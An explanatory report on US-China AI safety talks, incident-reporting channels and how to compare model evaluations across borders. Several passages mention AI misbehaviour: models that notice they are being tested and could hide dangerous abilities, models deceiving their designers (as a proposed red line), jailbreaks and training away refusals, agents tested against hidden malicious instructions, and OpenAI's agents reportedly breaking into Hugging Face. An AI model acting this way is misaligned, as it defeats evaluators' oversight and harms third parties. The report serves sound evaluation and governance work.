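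They would, however, have to agree on what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who on each side would answer the messages.

Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* offers the more detailed public agenda, though not an official one. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by the Chinese state broadcaster, had spoken to people involved in the negotiations. It proposed that the two sides define "major risk" and decide which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report. It also called for more countries to have a say.

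Chinese officials would often have information to share, because companies must report serious incidents to them within hours. But Trivium's podcast suggests, based on China's handling of COVID-19, that Beijing would withhold information about a major AI incident. The United States would also have reasons to stay silent, such as protecting a leading company or hiding a weakness that others could exploit.

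Private companies have already shared such information across the border. In September Calif, a small security firm in California, published a simulated attack on WeChat, the Chinese app that more than a billion people use for messages and payments. Calif used AI tools to help create software that could take over an account within seconds through an incoming call. Thorbecke reports that Calif told Tencent, WeChat's owner, which quickly fixed the flaws. This case involved a software vulnerability, not an escaped model, and Tencent had an obvious interest in hearing about it. A government might be less willing to tell a rival about its own failures.

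### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November about his goals for the next round, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would go further than sharing general opinions, because one government could learn from the other how to look for a dangerous capability, though not necessarily what the other had found.

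Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The main result Bessent announced, on CNBC, was that the leaders had agreed AI should not launch a major military operation without human involvement. According to VOA, no written statement after the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency's less specific version, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control".

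The difference matters because a general wish for human control doesn't limit any weapon. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) also points out that the Americans did not explain what human involvement means. It could mean that a commander has to approve every strike, or only the operation as a whole. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed on a narrower principle, that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

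The two sides then confirmed a second AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Neither government appears to have published any results. Three days before the planned date, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that would affect more models than an incident channel would, but both governments would have to impose duties on their own companies.

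Meanwhile, the dispute over chips and computing power continued. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports that on 1 December China's commerce ministry accused the United States of trying to suppress Chinese AI and objected to sanctions on Chinese start-ups. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

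### What scientists exchange

Scientists from both countries began meeting to discuss these risks before their governments agreed to a dialogue. The table compares the information passed through official and expert channels.

| Channel | Who takes part | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | The two governments | Opinions so far; testing methods if Bessent's plan succeeds |
| Incident channel | The two governments | Incident reports, once it works |
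| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists, including leading Chinese and Western ones | Opinions and proposed red lines |
| Singapore Consensus | Researchers from universities, companies and institutes | Research priorities |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, with advisers from over 30 countries | Published methods and results |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from around the world | Summaries of published evidence |
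| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, without China | Methods and some joint test results |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Governments that join the body, based in Shanghai | Policy positions and development plans so far |

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together scientists such as Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, carry out seriously harmful cyber attacks on its own, or be able to consistently deceive its designers about its ability to do these things. These proposals resemble the red lines that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the following year. The scientists don't need state approval to agree on red lines, but they have no power to enforce them on developers.

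The Singapore Consensus of 2025 covers research priorities rather than limits on AI. More than 100 contributors agreed on priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. This gives laboratories in both countries a common list of unsolved problems, though they can work on these without sharing their results.

The International AI Safety Report contains more evidence, but it depends on what developers and evaluators choose to publish, so it cannot include unpublished Chinese tests.

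The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a similar task and a broader political mandate. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. China has long wanted the UN to play the central role in AI governance. The panel can give governments a common summary of the science, but it has no power to inspect a model or demand data.

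The network of safety institutes is closest to the practical work of evaluation. Its members, including Britain and the United States, have tested models together and compared their methods. China is still not a member, so its institutes miss the joint exercises where evaluators learn why they get different results from the same model. They still learn some methods from public software, such as Britain's Inspect, and at meetings such as CnAISDA's workshop in July.

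China has also created its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and which was founded in Shanghai a year later. Schaefer, writing for DigiChina, sees it as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to persuade developing countries to use Chinese AI. Many of those countries can't afford the best American models and had little say in existing institutions, so she thinks the offer is more attractive than China's earlier attempts at technology governance. But she wants to see a broader range of countries join before she is convinced that it is gaining real support.

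## What does a valid comparison across borders require?

A score for a Chinese model is comparable with a score for an American one only if both models were tested with the same tasks, tools, language, number of attempts and safeguards. Joint tests by government institutes outside China have shown how much the language and the scoring can change a result. Even a valid comparison of scores shows little about how carefully the two developers work, how independent their evaluators are or how strict each country's law is. Judging those requires other evidence, much of which is private in both countries. China and the United States could compare dangerous capabilities without sharing their most sensitive tests, but they have announced no arrangement for doing so.

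### Models, companies, institutions and rules

A claim that one country is "ahead on AI safety" can mean any of four things, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

| Subject | Evidence needed | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Tests under the same conditions | Concluding from a bad score that the developer is careless |
| Company practice | Internal records, audits, decisions to delay or restrict a release | Concluding from silence that a company runs no tests |
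| Institutions | Who chooses the tests, who runs them and who can publish the results | Concluding from a name like "safety institute" that the body tests models |
| Rules | The text, its legal force and a record of enforcement | Concluding from a strict rule that companies obey it |

Silence is the easiest to misread, because the low share of Chinese releases with published safety results measures disclosure and not testing.

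Published promises can also make a company's safety work look stronger than it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. The review graded only what companies wrote in their frameworks, so it may underrate companies that do more than they write down and overrate those that do less. It concludes that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits.

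### Setting up the same test

A model's name does not fully identify what someone tested. For example, the Beijing institute got worse safety results from a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 tuned for long reasoning than from the standard one. Testers should record the exact version and, for an open-weight model, a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. They should also record who hosted the model, because a host may compress it to save money or add its own filters. Reproducing a few of the developer's published results, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2, is a good check on the set-up.

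The best public evidence on other settings comes from the international network of AI safety institutes, which has published three joint testing exercises. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third, which covered AI agents. In the hacking tests, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two anonymous open-weight models, E and F, on the 40 Cybench puzzles and the 79 easier Intercode tasks. They then changed one setting at a time.

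The choice of benchmark mattered most. Rewording the agents' instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect on the success rate, but it could greatly change how many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) the agents used. Without its Python tool, Model F used about 120 times as many tokens on Intercode. An evaluator who gives two models different tools but the same token limit could therefore stop one of them before it finishes.

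Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, though more capable models may benefit more from the higher limit. A higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's results and hardly affected the other's. Seah and colleagues name Model E as the sensitive one in their detailed results but Model F in their key findings. Publishing detailed results is useful because it lets readers find such inconsistencies.

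Some failures came from problems with the test set-up. The instructions for one task named a file that didn't exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as missing files or blocked internet access, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The same set-up can therefore handicap one model more than another, so testers need to read the transcripts before they attribute a failure to a lack of ability.

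Test questions in a model's training data can also distort a comparison. Such contamination might explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro did so much better on a public science test than on CAISI's private programming test, but the model may also be better at science than at programming. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would need public and private questions of similar difficulty on the same subject.

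Models may also differ in how often they notice that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected. In the joint exercise, the testers found at least two English transcripts from one agent and five from another in which the agent seemed aware of being in a simulation, though transcripts can't reveal awareness that a model doesn't mention.

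### How many attempts, and how much luck?

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task in a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%. Its chance of succeeding at least once is therefore 89%:

1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 67% in five attempts and 89% in ten. Evaluators could correctly report any of these figures for the same model, depending on how many attempts they allow. This affects existing results because Shanghai AI Lab gave each model one run at its hacking puzzles in 2025, while UK AISI allowed five attempts at its short tasks. The single-attempt rate is more useful for predicting how reliable a model is, and the ten-attempt rate for predicting what a patient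 attacker could do with it.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If 20% is an average over many tasks, the model may always solve a fifth of them and never solve the rest, in which case extra attempts add nothing. Real models fall between these two cases. In the joint exercise, Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some of its ten attempts but not in others, and solved the other 34 either every time or never. Evaluators should therefore publish results for each task as well as the average.

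Small numbers of runs also leave a lot to chance. Suppose one model completes a simulated attack in three of ten runs and another in six of ten. The second looks twice as good. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with such a result. The Wilson method, which works well for small samples, calculates it as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

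where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. The interval is about 11–60% for the first model and 31–83% for the second, so they overlap widely. Overlap alone doesn't prove that two models are equal, but a direct test gives the same warning. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in ten runs each, they would split them at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

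With 30 successes in 100 runs against 60 in 100, the intervals would be 22–40% and 50–69%, and the difference would be clear. Kimi K3's single success in ten attempts at the British simulated attack gives an interval of about 2–40%. That success proves that the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate reliably how often it would succeed.

Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty in their success rates fell over the first five attempts at the same tasks and then levelled off. After that, an evaluator would probably learn more from adding new tasks than from repeating the same ones.

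### What changes with the language

The language of a test can also change how two models compare. The part of the third exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information tested two other models, one large and closed (A) and one smaller and open-weight (B). When a user asked in English for help obtaining sensitive information, Model A refused 34% of requests and Model B 10%. In Chinese, Model B refused more often than Model A, 21% against 17%, but the test apparently contained only 29 such requests, so the difference is one answer. On fraud, both models refused less often in Chinese than in English.

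Korea's institute made a stronger comparison by matching each English task with its Korean translation. In 180 of 239 pairs, the agent passed both versions or failed both. It passed only the English version in 50 pairs and only the Korean version in nine. If language made no difference, those 59 pairs should have split roughly evenly. A comparison of Chinese and American models could use the same design by having each model attempt every task in both Chinese and English.

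An earlier joint exercise suggests that language usually has a moderate effect on safeguards in ordinary conversation. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages, including Mandarin, than in English, but stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. For requests that threatened someone's privacy, however, the results were worse in English.

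A model can also look safer in a language because it is less capable in that language. In the agent tests, both models resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team thought this was only because the models were worse at following Farsi instructions, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

Grading can also bias the results. Most large evaluations use another AI model as a judge, and Vij and colleagues found that their judge disagreed with human graders on 10.6% of answers in Mandarin and 18.9% in Japanese. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. Agents were harder to grade. On fraud tasks in Mandarin, the two AI judges in the third exercise disagreed with human graders 34% and 45% of the time, compared with 12% and 16% in English.

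The judges were more lenient than human graders in most languages, but stricter in Mandarin. If an evaluator tested a Chinese model in Chinese and an American model in English, the same judge could therefore make the Chinese model look less safe than human graders would. To check for this, bilingual graders could mark a random sample of answers in both languages without knowing which model wrote them.

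Even human graders need to agree on what counts as harm. The Canadian team pointed out that a test question about copying T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" made no sense under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there. Chinese and American laws differ much more on political speech. A joint test of catastrophic risk should cover only harms that both countries recognise, such as help with making a nerve agent.

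### Safeguards on, off or removed

Suppose a closed model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks when its developer switches off the safeguards, and an open-weight model can complete 40%. The table shows how often each would help an attacker under different conditions.

| Condition | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 10% | 4% |
| After an attacker removes what safeguards they can | 15% | 40% |
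| All safeguards off | 60% | 40% |

The open-weight model looks safer than the closed model as released because it has learned to refuse more requests. If removable safeguards are not counted, the closed model looks safer, because an attacker can train away the open-weight model's refusals but can only try to jailbreak the closed model. With all safeguards off, the open-weight model looks safer again.

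A company choosing a customer-service chatbot needs the first row, and someone estimating the danger from criminals needs the second. The last row shows what could happen if someone stole the closed model's weights or its developer published them. The Beijing institute's results show that the second row can't be guessed from the first, since jailbreaks caused what Tong and colleagues called a "substantial reshuffling" of their safety rankings.

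### Mapping one framework's thresholds to another's

A "yellow" rating under the framework of Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI has no automatic equivalent at Anthropic or OpenAI. A careful reader can still compare the thresholds by ignoring their names and working through four steps:

1. Write down the outcome each threshold is meant to prevent.
2. Identify the actor, such as a novice, a well-funded group or the model itself.
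3. List the evidence that would count as crossing it, and whether testers collect that evidence with safeguards on or off.
4. Record whether one threshold is broader than the other, whether they only partly overlap, or whether there is no counterpart.

The table applies the first three steps to biological weapons.

| | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, yellow line | Anthropic, CB-1 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
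| Outcome | A scenario that could contribute to catastrophic harm | Someone makes a known weapon | Partial |
| Actor | Depends on who has access to the model | A person with basic technical training | Partial |
| Evidence | In the lab's 2025 tests, expert-level scores on fixing experiments, or a combined score for knowledge and refusals | A judgement that the model gives significant help | Weak |

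For the fourth step, these thresholds partly overlap. A yellow rating would be a good reason to test a model against CB-1, but wouldn't show that the model had crossed that threshold. A small model could be rated yellow because it rarely refuses, even if it could offer little useful help.

The procedure fails when a framework has no threshold to compare. Anthropic has none for cyber attacks, and OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion. It also works badly when the Chinese verdict depends on the deployment environment, because a model could then move from yellow to green without changing.

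In principle, everyone could convert their thresholds into a common unit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Brian Tse of Concordia AI, points to an international safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. If a yellow line meant a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people, anyone could compare it with CB-1. But the SaferAI review graded the frameworks of 12 companies, and none of them publishes such figures for the risks it has identified. The paper also finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage frontier risks, so two groups of experts could give very different probabilities for the same model.

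Readers also need to check each framework's date. xAI's draft included specific thresholds that were missing from the final version of August 2025. By then the company had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's limits.

### A ledger for rules and institutions

Rules don't produce scores, so an average or a ranking would hide more than it explained. A ledger is more useful. It has one row per rule and separate columns for the text, its legal force, how it applies in practice, what the public can see and what remains unknown. China's incident-reporting measures would look like this:

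| Rule | Text | Legal force | Application | Public evidence | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's incident-reporting measures | Report serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most other companies | Binding since November 2025, with penalties under existing laws | Depends mainly on damage, so a model that deceives its testers harmlessly would probably not count | Companies report to officials, with no matching duty to tell the public | Whether any developer has reported an incident caused by an AI agent, and what officials did |

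The last column is the most important to fill in honestly, because readers may take an empty cell as a reason to assume the worst of a rival and the best of their own side. American rules have unknowns too. California can fine large developers that violate their own safety frameworks, but it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. For example, it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise only to "consider" a pause.

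Comparing institutions also requires asking whether their evaluators are independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which the evaluators can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests themselves, and keep doing so over time. Evaluators can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them.

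Participants in the three joint exercises had different roles. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new fraud tasks and tools for the third exercise, translated the tests into Kiswahili and helped with the analysis, but there is no record that it ran a model. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, ran tests in the hacking part that others had designed.

By this standard, Shanghai AI Lab can be fairly independent when it downloads an open-weight model, because it can choose, run and repeat the tests. It is less independent when it tests Claude through Anthropic's ordinary commercial service, because Anthropic could close its account or change the model. China's open releases have therefore made its models easier to check than America's, regardless of what Chinese companies publish about them.

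### How to share a dangerous test

The most informative tests are often the hardest to share, because they could help attackers and lose their value once developers have seen them. Sending the questions to a closed model through its ordinary service also risks exposing them, because the developer may keep a copy.

The simplest solution is for the two sides to agree on the subject, difficulty, tools, number of attempts and scoring rules. Each would then write its own questions, keep them secret and share only the scores. To check whether the two tests measure the same thing, both sides could run their tests on the same set of open-weight models, as examiners can link two different exams by having some pupils take both. If the Chinese and American tests rank those models in the same order, with similar gaps, each side would have some reason to trust the other's scores for models it can't test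 itself.

This would work best for hacking, where a program can check whether an attack succeeded. In biology, experts have to judge whether a written protocol is feasible, and each side would have to trust the other's experts.

Secure evaluation would let both sides use the same questions. One party would load its questions and the other its model into a sealed computing environment that releases only the final scores. Special hardware can encrypt data while a program is using it and produce a signed record of which program ran. But testers couldn't read the transcripts, so they might miss a broken task or signs that the model had detected the test. They could reduce this problem by practising with harmless tasks first and letting a few approved people inspect a sample of the transcripts.

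A neutral third party could hold the questions from both sides, run the tests and publish a summary. Singapore is a plausible host. Its institute led the multilingual exercise and the part of the third exercise on fraud and leaks, and Singaporean delegates attended CnAISDA's workshop in July 2026. But Adan and colleagues' findings suggest that whoever runs the models will have the most influence. China and the United States would therefore need to agree beforehand who chooses the tasks, who can order a repeat and whether either government can block publication.

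Shanghai AI Lab and the British institute could start with something much less sensitive. The hacking part of the third joint exercise used public benchmarks and openly released models, and its version of Cybench came from CAISI, which has published the code. Shanghai AI Lab could already run the same code on the same models. If its results differed from the British institute's, the two could look for the reason without revealing a secret test or an unreleased model.

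### What each side would rather not reveal

American developers would worry about leaks of their models' weights and training methods, and about a foreign evaluator using its access for distillation. CAISI might hesitate to share its elicitation methods because they can also make a model more useful to an attacker.

Chinese developers have reason to fear how Washington would use the results, given its blacklisting of Z.ai and the Commerce Secretary's comments on CAISI's DeepSeek tests. Washington could cite a poor safety score to justify a ban, or a very high capability score to justify tighter chip controls. Tests of unreleased models would also show how far China is from the frontier, which its companies may prefer to keep vague.

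Both governments have secrets to protect. A realistic hacking test may use security flaws that a country's intelligence services still exploit or that its power companies haven't fixed. Sharing the results could reveal almost as much as sharing the questions.

A useful agreement would let each side check specific claims while revealing as little as possible. An inspector could check that a company released the model it had tested by comparing the fingerprints of the two sets of weights. This is easy for open-weight models. For a closed model, the inspector would need access to the company's servers, or hardware that reports the fingerprint reliably. Chinese and American officials may not trust each other's hardware for this. A matching fingerprint also doesn't prove that the company kept the same filters and instructions around the model.

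A developer could show that it tested a model before launch by giving a third party a sealed, dated copy of the results. The third party could open the copy after an incident, or open a few such copies at random. This would expose a company that made up its tests after launch, though not one that ran easy tests on time. Cryptographers have also developed ways to prove that a particular model produced a particular score without disclosing the model's weights, but these still take far too much computation for the largest models.

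Li Yangchun, one of the drafters of TC260's framework, has described a system of third-party verification for China that could be a starting point. A foreign government would trust it more if the third parties included someone from outside China, and the same applies to Beijing's trust in American audits. Zhou Bowen's proposal that countries explore recognising each other's evaluation results would depend on this kind of access.

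It would be harder to verify that a country had reported every serious incident, because an inspector can't easily prove that a report is missing. Computer logs that companies can't alter would help, and so would legal protection for employees who report a cover-up. The victims may be the best check. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, and a Chinese company attacked by an American agent, or an American company attacked by a Chinese one, would have its own evidence to compare with the official report.
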